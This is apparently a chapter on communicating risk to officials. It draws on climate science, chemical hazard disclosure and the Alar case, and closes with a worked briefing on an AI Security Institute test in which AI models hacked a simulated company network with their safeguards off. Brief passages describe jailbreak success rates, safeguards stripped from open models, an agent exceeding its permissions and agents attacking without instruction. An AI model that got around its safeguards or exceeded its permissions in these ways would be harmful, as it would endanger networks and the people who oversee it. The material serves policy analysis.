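*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that climate scientists more often err on the side of "least drama", although sceptics often accuse them of alarmism. Scientists value restraint, scepticism and moderation, so they may think a dramatic finding needs more evidence than a dull one.

Their evidence includes studies showing that the IPCC had underestimated some important physical changes. They also examine predictions about Arctic ozone loss and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. An assessment can understate a risk without saying anything false. In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected 18–59 cm of sea-level rise by the end of the century, but left out possible rapid changes in ice flow because too little research existed to estimate them. The summary disclosed the omission, but an official who wrote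 down only "59 cm" would have taken it for the worst case.

The pattern of underestimation doesn't hold for everything. Hausfather and colleagues found no evidence that climate models had systematically overestimated or underestimated the rise in global temperature, and the IPCC's first report projected faster warming than occurred. When a newspaper essay claimed that scientists had badly underestimated climate change, Alexis Berg, a Harvard researcher who reviewed it for Science Feedback, replied that their projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. Brysse and colleagues also acknowledge some cases of overprediction. Case studies can show that caution sometimes distorts a forecast, but not how often this happens.

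People discussing AI risk already overstate the argument that climate scientists are too cautious. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes the IPCC as having understated the pace of climate change in general. The record supports that for some effects, such as sea-level rise, but not for temperature. It would therefore be a mistake to raise every official estimate of AI risk on the assumption that scientists are always too cautious.

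### "Twelve years left"

The 2018 report on 1.5°C led to a distortion in the other direction. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how it happened. The IPCC concluded that global warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years after the report, if it continued at its current rate. The *Guardian* then ran the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN".

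The headline gave only the early end of the range and left out the word "likely". Most importantly, it turned a date for reaching a certain temperature into a deadline for avoiding catastrophe. The damage from climate change increases with each fraction of a degree, so 1.6°C is worse than 1.5°C, but the damage doesn't jump suddenly between them.

The 2030 date did have a basis in the science. The same IPCC report found that keeping warming to about 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by roughly 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. "Emissions need to fall by nearly half in 12 years to meet this target" would have been urgent and accurate. The early end of the range has also held up well. Global average warming passed 1.5°C in 2024, although the IPCC's range refers to an average over more than a single year.

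Asayama and colleagues accept that the deadline helped to create a sense of urgency. They link it to school strikes and the UK parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. But they give several reasons to think that deadlines are dangerous:

- Officials may look for ways to extend a deadline instead of meeting it. They could, for example, allow temperatures to overshoot the target for a while, or use solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight away from the Earth), which buys time without reducing emissions.
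- A government could use an "emergency" to justify authoritarian measures.
- People may become cynical when the date passes and the world hasn't ended.
- A policy that meets the deadline may look successful even if it is unfair.

The paper supports these points with argument rather than measurement, and it doesn't show that the 12-year slogan reduced anyone's trust. But deadlines do pass. In 2017 seven prominent figures wrote in *Nature* that the world had three years to safeguard the climate, and that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions didn't start falling after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) noted the date's arrival with the question "Now what?" Anyone who publishes a deadline should first decide how to answer that question when it passes.

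Asayama and colleagues also blame the IPCC for staying silent while activists claimed that "science says" there were 12 years left. The IPCC had reason to avoid a political argument, but it could have corrected a misquotation of its own report without favouring any policy.

### The extreme that became "business as usual"

Climate researchers later built a new set of scenarios and called the highest one RCP8.5, after the extra heat it assumes by 2100 (8.5 watts per square metre). They meant it as the top of a range, but many studies and news stories presented it as "business as usual", the same label Hansen had given his highest scenario.

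In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised the practice of presenting RCP8.5, an extreme emissions scenario, as the default. The scenario assumed a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which had become very unlikely as clean energy got cheaper. They expected policies already in place to lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. They also worried that treating the extreme as the default made the problem look harder to solve than it was.

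Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied that RCP8.5 matched total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1%, and that it remained useful for planning up to 2050. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended heavily on land-use emissions, which are hard to measure, while fossil fuel emissions were falling behind the scenario. Other defenders pointed out that thawing permafrost and similar feedbacks could add greenhouse gases even if people emitted less.

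Hausfather and Peters have largely won the argument against calling RCP8.5 "business as usual". In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, and the researchers designing scenarios for the next round of climate models now consider them implausible. RCP8.5 can still serve as a stress test for a sea wall or a power station, as long as advisers don't present it to ministers as what will happen if governments do nothing new.

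AI has similar scenarios. MIT's survey assumed no new precautions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's highest estimates assumed rapid progress. A briefer could easily call either one "business as usual". The fast scenario may not stay at the edge of the range, though, because AI has recently progressed faster than most forecasters expected. A briefer should update the odds given for each scenario at least once a year.

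### What fear does

Climate researchers have tested frightening messages for longer than AI researchers have. Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole described two small British studies in *"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009). Frightening pictures caught people's attention and made climate change seem important, but left them feeling they could do little about it. Pictures of everyday actions made people feel more able to act, but the problem seemed less important to them.

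Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that frightening messages can reduce belief in global warming. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), they gave 97 students an article about global warming that ended with either catastrophe or possible solutions. Students who believed strongly that the world is fair became more sceptical after the catastrophic ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one. A second experiment gave similar results, but it had only 45 participants, so the effect needs testing in larger samples.

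Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a much larger study in 2024, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They compared 11 short interventions, including one designed to provoke negative emotions, and measured four outcomes, the last of which was participants' work on a tedious task that paid for real trees.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer to home | 2.3% increase |
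| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% increase |
| Willingness to share information | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1% increase |
| Effort to plant trees | None | No increase, and several interventions reduced it |

The effects were small and mostly limited to people who weren't already sceptical. Frightening messages ranked first only for sharing, which takes almost no effort. An organisation that judges its warnings by how often people share them will therefore tend to choose frightening ones, even if they do little to change beliefs or prompt action. None of these studies tested officials, who can act on a warning in ways most people can't. Still, a briefer shouldn't assume that an official who forwards an alarming memo has understood it or will act on it.

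### An IPCC for AI?

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Its chair, Bengio, acknowledges the IPCC's influence in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, but governments have much less control over its text than over the IPCC's. Outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the government-nominated advisers, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The advisers give "technical feedback only", and the writers decide which comments to accept. Bengio and colleagues describe no stage at which governments approve the text, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

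This independence avoids the all-night negotiations, but it also means no minister has agreed to the report's text. A disclaimer states that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The report lists China among the countries that nominated advisers, but not the United States, where most leading AI companies are based. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, so the report isn't entirely separate from government.

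In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control "unusually ambiguous", and trace the experts' disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and how people will use it. They present four scenarios for progress up to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration, and list gaps in the evidence in each section. They also warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how a system will perform in real use. Officials can learn from the report why experts disagree, but "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" doesn't help a minister who needs to know whether a risk is above 2%.

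The strongest argument against copying the IPCC exactly is that it publishes too slowly for AI. It has produced six main reports in 37 years, about one every six years. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold between reports. Even between yearly reports, it would more than triple. The 2026 edition came out too early to include the Hugging Face incident. A second body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, plans shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects between its annual reports.

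The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, in July 2026. It warned that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities, and that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. This closely resembles the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*. But Bengio also co-signed the message released with the UN report, so the two warnings aren't fully independent.

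Companies hold much of the evidence on AI, unlike with climate change or pandemics. Participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* wanted an independent body to collect such information. Their model was NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, set up after companies hesitated to share safety data with regulators.

Governments could gain some ownership of the *International AI Safety Report* while leaving scientists in control of the text. They could agree in advance on the questions it should answer, then publish a formal response to each edition, stating which findings they accept and what they will do about them. A government that disagreed with a finding would have to explain why publicly.

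## Chemical hazards: worst cases, disclosure and disputed alarms

AI companies hold much of the evidence about the dangers of their own products, as chemical companies once did. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, and about 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped over the city. The state government eventually confirmed 3,787 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher. Many of the factory's neighbours didn't know what it stored, and doctors didn't know what had poisoned their patients.

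Union Carbide made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 a leak of other chemicals there sent about 135 people to hospital, and the next year Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The act required companies to tell local planners and fire departments which hazardous chemicals they held and how much. Many also had to publish their toxic emissions every year. The act set no limits on emissions, but the reported totals fell by almost half over the following decade, partly because companies changed how they measured them.

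### Modelling the worst release

A chemical inventory shows neighbours what a plant stores but not how far a release could spread. In 1990 Congress directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make plants estimate that distance. According to DLA Piper's *EPA proposes revisions to the prescriptive Risk Management Program* (2026), the resulting program makes each site's owner or operator responsible for preventing accidental releases and limiting their consequences. Around 15,000 sites had to file plans by June 1999, and most had to model two kinds of accident.

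| | Worst case | Alternative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Everything in the largest vessel or pipe, with a toxic gas escaping in ten minutes | A likelier accident, such as a split hose |
| Weather | Light wind and very stable air | Typical conditions |
| Safeguards that count | Only those that need no person, power or moving part, such as a wall around the tank | Also shut-off valves and water sprays |
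| Result | How far the harm could reach and how many people live within that distance | The same |

The weather assumptions matter a great deal. For a gas about as heavy as air, released at ground level, a standard formula gives the concentration directly downwind:

concentration = release rate ÷ (π × wind speed × sideways spread × vertical spread)

The EPA's default wind speed is 1.5 metres per second for the worst case and 3 for the alternative scenario, and halving the wind speed doubles the concentration. The worst case also assumes very stable air, in which the gas spreads only half as far sideways and a third as far vertically at a distance of one kilometre in open country. The same leak is therefore about 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 times as concentrated in the worst-case weather.

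An official could easily mistake the number of people living within the worst-case distance for the likely death toll, which would be far lower. Suppose 12,000 people live within that distance. Gas drifts downwind, so a cloud covering a 30-degree wedge of the circle would reach about 1,000 of them. The distance also marks how far away the gas could still cause serious injury, so it would not necessarily kill everyone it reached.

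The rules don't require a probability for either scenario. A mayor can use the scenarios to work out where to put sirens and which schools need an evacuation plan. To decide whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile, the mayor would also need to know how likely the accident is.

### Telling the neighbours without telling attackers

Some companies presented their worst-case scenarios before they had to. In 1994, chemical plants in West Virginia's Kanawha Valley, which includes Institute, explained theirs to residents at a public event called Safety Street. Residents could ask plant managers what they were doing to prevent such accidents.

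The EPA had planned to put every plant's scenarios on the internet. The FBI and other security agencies objected that a searchable national list showing how many people were at risk around each site would help terrorists choose targets. Environmental groups replied that the plants were easy to find anyway, and that secrecy would leave the tanks just as dangerous while reducing the pressure to make them safer.

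Congress sided mostly with the security agencies. An August 1999 law blocked public access to the scenarios for a year, but required plants to hold public meetings or, if they were small businesses, post a summary. From 2000, people could read paper copies in federal reading rooms, where they could take notes but not make photocopies. They could look up only ten plants a month besides those in their own area. Local officials could get the full scenarios but faced penalties for passing them on improperly.

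The dispute was about who should know of the danger, but some sites could remove it. Washington's main sewage works kept chlorine in railway tank cars until the attacks of 11 September 2001, then got rid of them within weeks and switched to a form of bleach. This left much less for the public to worry about or for an attacker to exploit.

Congress wrote the worst-case duty into the 1990 law, so the EPA can't repeal it by changing its own rules. The requirements around it have been much less stable. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) describes a 2017 rule with many provisions that never took effect, a 2019 rule that rescinded or modified much of it, and a 2024 rule that restored and expanded many of the same provisions. Most of the resulting lawsuits are still pending.

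In February 2026 the EPA proposed another reversal, covering 14 parts of the programme. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) includes changes to the duty to analyse safer technologies. The EPA also wants to revise the 2024 rule's provision letting people within six miles of a plant ask for information about its hazards. In August Spencer Fane reported in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that the comment period had closed, and expected a final rule later in the year.

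The European Union's rules are named after Seveso, an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. Operators of the most hazardous sites must write a safety report describing possible major accidents and either how likely they are or the conditions in which they would occur. People who could be affected must receive safety information at least every five years without having to ask. Authorities must also consider the hazard when they decide what to allow nearby. The US programme has no equivalent federal control over land use, so a town can approve a school beside a plant even after reading the plant's worst-case scenario.

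### What people hear in the word "carcinogen"

Disclosure informs people only if they understand what companies disclose. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic gave the same questionnaire to 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. (The full 1992 article lists Neil under her former name, Kraus.) They spent almost a year writing questions simple enough for the public and precise enough for toxicologists.

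Toxicologists work on the principle that the dose makes the poison. The public accepted this for prescription drugs but tended to see other chemicals as either safe or dangerous. Fewer than half of the Portland respondents, and fewer than a quarter in a later national sample, recognised that exposure to a carcinogen doesn't make a person likely to get cancer. About 30% did not agree that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10 million was too small to worry about. If all 250 million Americans of the time had faced that risk, it would have caused about 25 cancers over their lifetimes.

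*Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, found much the same in a survey of 150 toxicologists and 1,506 members of the public in Canada. Most of the public (56%) thought natural chemicals were less harmful than man-made ones, while 84% of the toxicologists disagreed. Some of this confusion has lasted. In Switzerland, *"Chemophobia" Today* (Saleh, Bearth and Siegrist, 2019) found that most people were unaware of the similarities between natural and synthetic chemicals.

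The toxicologists also disagreed among themselves about their main method, testing chemicals on animals. In the US survey, 41% agreed and 58% disagreed that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in people, according to *Advancing the One Health Framework in EU Plant Protection Product Regulation*. In Canada, 66% of toxicologists agreed that animals' reactions to chemicals reliably predict people's, but only 51% agreed when the statement was about cancer. Among the Canadian public, 60% agreed with the general statement and 82% with the one about cancer.

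Scientists have good reason to doubt some animal test results, since laboratories use very high doses and some tumours develop in ways that don't occur in people. But Neil and colleagues found that toxicologists who worked for industry had more confidence than other toxicologists in animal tests generally, and less when a test pointed to cancer. AI company staff could easily treat safety tests the same way, which is another reason to agree in advance on which results would count as dangerous.

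### Solder flux and dry-cleaning solvent

Two British studies applied the mental models method to people who handle chemicals at work. *The Use of Mental Models in Chemical Risk Protection* (Cox, Niewöhner and colleagues, 2003) compared what experts and users believed about rosin-based solder flux, which gives off fumes that can cause asthma, and perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent.

In *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Mental Models Approach*, Niewöhner, Cox and colleagues (2004) then tried to improve on suppliers' safety data sheets. They tested new text in firms with fewer than 25 employees, using postal questionnaires, think-aloud interviews and small discussion groups.

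Only 7–12% of the postal questionnaires came back, although the researchers offered money and also asked by telephone. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* attributes this to small firms' thin profit margins, which leave them spending little on health and safety and unwilling to take part in surveys about it. The owners who replied were probably more interested in safety than those who didn't, so the replies may reveal little about the firms that most needed help. Legislators' offices are no easier to reach; only about 2% answered the 2021 survey on AI.

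The new text improved comprehension, but the researchers assessed this qualitatively and did not assign readers at random, so the size of the benefit is unclear. They learned as much about workers' views of the risks from testing the text as from the original interviews. Niewöhner and colleagues concluded that the method helps produce relevant messages but questioned whether written information can do much for safety in small businesses. For example, a dry cleaner may understand the solvent's risks but be unable to afford a better machine.

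### Alar: two accounts of one alarm

Alar was the trade name of daminozide, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer and improve their colour. When processors heated treated apples to make juice or sauce, some of the daminozide turned into UDMH, which had caused tumours in laboratory animals. The EPA proposed a ban in 1985, but its scientific advisers found the animal studies inadequate, so the agency asked for new ones.

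On 26 February 1989 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* called daminozide, sold as Alar, "the most potent cancer-causing agent in our food supply". It relied on a report by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, which estimated that UDMH, a breakdown product of daminozide, would give cancer to about 1 in 4,200 children exposed to it before the age of six. Schools stopped serving apples, and apple sales fell. The manufacturer, Uniroyal, stopped selling Alar for use on food in the United States that June.

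Critics regard this as a classic false alarm. The NRDC's estimate relied partly on the studies that the advisers had rejected, and a public relations firm had planned the publicity. The EPA estimated the risk from a lifetime of exposure at about 1 in 22,000. British government advisers concluded that even children who consumed the most apples and juice faced no risk. Growers, many of whom said they didn't use Alar, claimed more than $100 million in losses.

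Defenders of the broadcast point out that the EPA had already decided to seek a ban before it aired. Newer studies also found tumours, and the agency still classed UDMH as a probable human carcinogen. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences agreed with the NRDC's broader complaint that pesticide rules took too little account of what children eat. The growers sued CBS and lost because they couldn't show that the broadcast was false.

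Both accounts are easier to understand with the baseline included. If about one in three people get cancer anyway, the NRDC's figure would raise a child's chance from 33.33% to 33.36%. Parents had no reason to panic over a glass of juice at that level of risk, but a regulator had good reason to act, because across 20 million young children it would mean almost 5,000 extra cancers. The broadcast gave parents a warning that was more useful to the EPA. Government agencies then told people that apples were safe to eat while the EPA pursued its ban. This was consistent, but it must have sounded contradictory to anyone who thought a carcinogen was dangerous at any dose.

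"Exaggerated warning about a small risk" describes the Alar case better than "false alarm" does, because Alar's withdrawal removed the exposure, and nobody could have identified the few extra cancers among the millions that occur anyway.

### How many alarms were false?

The European Environment Agency published the best-known attempt to count unnecessary precautions. Steffen Foss Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases in which critics alleged that governments had regulated a danger that was minor or didn't exist. They judged only four of the claims correct:

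- the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign
- restrictions on food irradiation
- extra corn planting in 1971, after a crop disease had caused fears of heavy losses
- action against saccharin, an artificial sweetener

Only saccharin fits the usual picture of a chemical scare. American regulators proposed banning it in 1977 because it caused bladder tumours in rats, and scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind the tumours didn't apply to people.

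Hansen and Tickner judged about a third of the 88 cases to be real risks, such as acid rain damage to mountain forests. They considered another third, including mobile phones, unresolved. The rest were mostly alarms that led to no regulation, cases where critics had defined the risk too narrowly, or cases where reducing one risk had increased another.

The researchers found the cases by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and by interviewing experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. This makes the low count more impressive, since those critics had reason to choose their best examples. But the 88 cases are not a random sample of precautions, because they leave out pointless rules that nobody wrote about, so 4 in 88 (about 5%) can't be taken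 as the rate at which precaution goes wrong.

The definition also keeps the number low. A case counted as a false positive only if a government had regulated in response to the feared risk and there was at least "high confidence" (67–95%) that the risk did not exist. If every case in the undecided third turned out to be harmless, the total would rise from four to about 33. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't count because no government regulated the vaccine in response. Some parents who believed the claim left their children unprotected against measles.

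In *Regulatory False Positives*, Louis Anthony Cox (2007) objected to how an earlier version of the study classified the cases. Cox argued that it called some risks "real" without evidence of harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values or a statistical association as proof of cause. The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of precautionary regulation, made related complaints in an article published by Cambridge Network. The article wrongly listed the MMR vaccine among the undecided cases, when the chapter's text gives it as an example of an unregulated alarm.

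These objections undermine Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that "fear of false positives is misplaced". Their evidence supports the narrower claim that people often call a precaution unnecessary before anyone has shown that it was. An official who hears that AI warnings are "just like" some earlier scare should check what happened in that case before accepting the comparison.

### What AI regulators could borrow

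The most useful feature of the American system is that each scenario covers a particular site, and the law requires the site's operator to produce it. AI scenarios usually involve an unnamed "developer", so nobody has to answer for them. A government could instead require each company to describe what might go wrong with a named model and what the company would do about it.

Presenting a worst case alongside a likelier one would also help. In a hypothetical worst case, thieves copy a model, remove its safeguards and go unnoticed for a month. In a likelier case, an agent exceeds its permissions on a customer's network and monitoring stops it within an hour. An official who sees both is less likely to mistake the worst case for a forecast, and can ask which safeguards account for the difference. AI worst cases should also follow the chemical rule about safeguards, giving no credit to monitoring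 that someone could switch off or to a refusal that a clever prompt could get around.

Disclosure and security would conflict here as they did in 1999. A detailed account of how a model helps someone make a pathogen could help an attacker. One answer is to give the full scenario to cleared officials and publish a version with the consequences, the safeguards and the operator's name. Who decides what to leave out also matters. Congress and federal agencies decided for chemical plants, whereas Anthropic chose the redactions in METR's assessment of the company's progress. A company may have good security reasons for removing a passage, but it also has an interest in removing embarrassing ones.

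AI has no counterpart to the physics used to estimate how far a toxic gas will spread. An engineer knows how much chlorine is in a tank, and researchers have checked their models of drifting gas against real releases. Two engineers who start from the same assumptions should therefore get similar distances. No formula converts an AI model's size or training into a number of deaths, and drawing a circle around a data centre to show the area at risk would mean little because thieves could run a stolen copy of the model anywhere.

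An AI worst case would therefore depend much more on the judgement of whoever wrote it. A regulator could have the company and an outside team write separate versions from the same information. If one team's worst case was a brief service failure and the other's was thousands of deaths, the regulator would know not to rely heavily on either, and could ask which assumptions caused the difference.

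## Designing and testing a briefing for officials

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. An official could misread this as proof that no computer is safe, or as a stunt in a rigged test. Both misreadings start from true details, so this is a good result to practise writing a briefing on.

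### What the institute found

AISI spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, with help from a security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts the network with a small, weakly defended one that an AI model first beat in April. Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The models started without a password and had to take control of a fictional company's research computers.

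GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the test conditions. The models' safeguards were off. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was responding to alarms. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. One set of Windows protections was off, and the software lacked recent patches.

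Other conditions made the attack harder than many real attacks. The network had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that real companies accumulate, and no person was directing the models. A briefer who lists only the reassuring conditions also distorts the result.

All 23 successful runs attacked the same network, so they are strong evidence about Zero Energy but much weaker evidence about other networks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation done with OpenAI, found less complete success on a wider set of targets. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

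### Eight steps

Suppose a health minister has to decide by 29 January whether to pay for staff to monitor hospital computer networks day and night. The costs below are also invented. The evidence on how officials respond to warnings suggests eight steps for the briefing.

| Step | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name the decision and its deadline | Historical | Ford acted within two weeks in 1976 on a costed plan with a deadline |
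| Find out what this official already believes | Experimental, but not on officials | Messages written with the mental models method improved at least one measure in all 12 studies |
| Choose the few missing links that matter | Judgement | Radon interviews revealed a mistaken belief that more cancer statistics would not have corrected |
| State the evidence plainly, with its conditions | Experimental for plainness, historical for conditions | Lee's policymakers moved towards plainly stated findings; reporters attached Hansen's 99% to the wrong claim |
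| Show the spread of expert opinion | Experimental, but not robust | Bosetti and colleagues' policymakers tended to move further when they saw every model's estimate |
| Disclose interests | Historical | Secrecy about the WHO's advisers fed suspicion after the 2009 pandemic |
| Offer options of different cost | Historical | Britain had no worked-out plan for a lockdown in early 2020 |
| Say what would change the assessment, and when you will review it | Historical | The 1976 vaccination programme had no stop rule |

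"Historical" here mostly means that someone left the step out and things went badly. This is weaker evidence than showing that including the step helps. Nobody appears to have tested the eight steps together.

A ten-minute call to the minister's adviser could cover the second step. Suppose the adviser says that AI companies block this sort of thing, and that the hospitals' software would raise the alarm anyway. Both beliefs are partly right, but each leaves out a link that matters to the decision.

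Safeguards do block many harmful requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its rules on hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59% (1 − 0.915¹⁰). This is only an illustration, because a whole attack needs many requests and OpenAI also monitors accounts. The adviser's bigger omission is that anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that open models trail the best ones by four to six months, and that the NCSC expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027.

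An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes an exercise in which a US government team took over the Windows networks of two organisations. Staff at one cut off infected machines within 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones, and nobody responded. Zero Energy, which has no defenders, is therefore closer to some real organisations than it sounds.

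The page for the minister should explain those two links. The details of the router and the Windows protections can go in an annex for the department's engineers.

The spread of opinion is harder to convey. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise "a proportion" of British company networks. "A proportion" could mean 2% or 60%. The briefer should ask the NCSC what proportion it meant and, if nobody there knows, tell the minister that.

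Barrett and colleagues recommend showing non-expert decision-makers the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the level of confidence separately. Doing this for each claim helps. For example, there is strong evidence that these models can beat Zero Energy but weak evidence that they could beat a well-defended hospital.

### The result in two sentences

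An alarmist version might read:

> AI can now break into any company's network in five hours for $50. Hospitals, banks and power stations are defenceless.

The figures come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Real coverage came close to this version. Benchmark.pl ran the headline *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026), which means "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it." The summary mentions a test range, but a reader who saw only the headline could think that a public chatbot had broken through the country's actual defences.

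A dismissive version is just as easy to write:

> OpenAI's models won a hacking game after the government turned off their safeguards and set up the network wrongly. Real organisations have security teams, so the result doesn't apply to them.

The first sentence is true apart from the word "game". The conclusion after "so" doesn't follow, because some security teams don't respond and the models' ability had still risen sharply since the summer.

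An accurate version keeps the conditions next to the result:

> With their safeguards off, two OpenAI models broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in all 23 completed runs, without human help. This shows a big rise in hacking ability. But nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the test doesn't measure how often such attacks would succeed against a defended organisation.

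This is about three times as long as the alarmist version. A minister who repeats it will shorten it, so the briefer should decide which condition matters most. For a decision about monitoring, the most important condition is that nobody was defending the network.

### The result on one page

> This briefing on monitoring hospital networks is for decision by 29 January 2027. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in all 23 completed runs, without human help. An older model always failed. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was responding to alarms, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. We expect attackers to be able to download models this capable during 2027 and remove any safeguards. We don't know how often they would succeed against a hospital, because the test covered one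 small, undefended network. Staff who respond quickly could stop some attacks. A senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, while some researchers expect defences to catch up over the next two decades. The options are to (1) disconnect equipment that doesn't need the internet (£3 million), (2) also monitor networks day and night (£40 million a year), or (3) also replace systems that nobody can patch (£400 million). If hospital staff stopped these models in a realistic exercise, option 3 would be less urgent. If a downloadable model broke into the institute's network, waiting would be riskier. We will review this briefing by 1 March, or sooner if either happens. OpenAI benefits when its models look powerful, and our team would run the monitoring in option 2.

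The NCSC official is Dave Chismon, whose view Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The review date is based on open models trailing the best ones by four to six months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so an open equivalent could appear between mid-March and mid-May. An open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, an older model that also beat the network, could appear sooner, so the page names an event that would bring the review forward.

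The page contains no recommendation. If the minister wants one, the briefer can put it on a separate sheet so that it isn't mistaken for a finding.

It also leaves out extinction and loss of control. AISI told the models to break in, so the test measures what AI can do when someone directs it to attack. A briefing on loss of control could use the result as evidence of capability, but it would also need a case like the Hugging Face incident, in which nobody had told the agents to attack.

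### An existing booklet

The Federation of American Scientists wrote its May 2026 booklet for US policymakers in general, to go with a longer report produced with the Future of Life Institute. The booklet is best at explaining how opinions differ. It applies its three views of AI to cyberattacks: people who see AI as hype would call the danger overrated, those who see it as a normal technology would trust that defences will spread, and those who expect superintelligence would want drastic new regulation. It also divides a risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. For the health minister, these would be who might attack, which hospital systems are exposed and what would happen to patients.

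The booklet does less well on the other steps. It gives no probabilities, costs or deadlines. It puts government expertise first but doesn't rank its six other recommendations, so an official who can fund only one of them can't tell which to choose. It mentions the Future of Life Institute only by its initials and doesn't explain that the institute campaigns on AI risk. It suggests asking advocates what evidence would change their minds, but doesn't answer that question about its own proposals.

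It also describes fully autonomous cyber operations as "limited", without a date or a test result. Zero Energy doesn't prove this wrong, since a simulation isn't a real operation, but a reader in December can't tell whether the description is still accurate. A review date on the cover would help.

Some of these gaps are unavoidable, because a booklet for everyone can't cover each reader's decision. The booklet would work well as background reading for a one-page note.

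### Warnings with levels and expiry dates

A minister who receives a page like this after every new model will soon stop reading them. A warning schedule can limit the number of pages sent by setting in advance which results justify which response. The thresholds and periods here are illustrative and rest on judgement supported by history.

| Level | Threshold | Response | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
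| Watch | A model breaks into a weakly defended test network | Specialists read a quarterly note | 12 months |
| Prepare | A model breaks into a well-secured but undefended test network in at least half its runs | The minister gets one page and considers the cheaper steps | 6 months |
| Act | A model does the same against active defenders, or a downloadable model reaches "prepare" | The minister decides on the costlier steps within weeks | 3 months |
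| Emergency | An AI agent disrupts an essential service without a person directing each step | Someone rings the minister's private office | 2 weeks |

On this scale, the network that fell in April was a "watch" and Zero Energy is a "prepare". The minister would have received one page in eight months. When a warning expires, the body that issued it must renew, change or withdraw it and publish the reason. It shouldn't let a warning lapse just because nobody ran another test.

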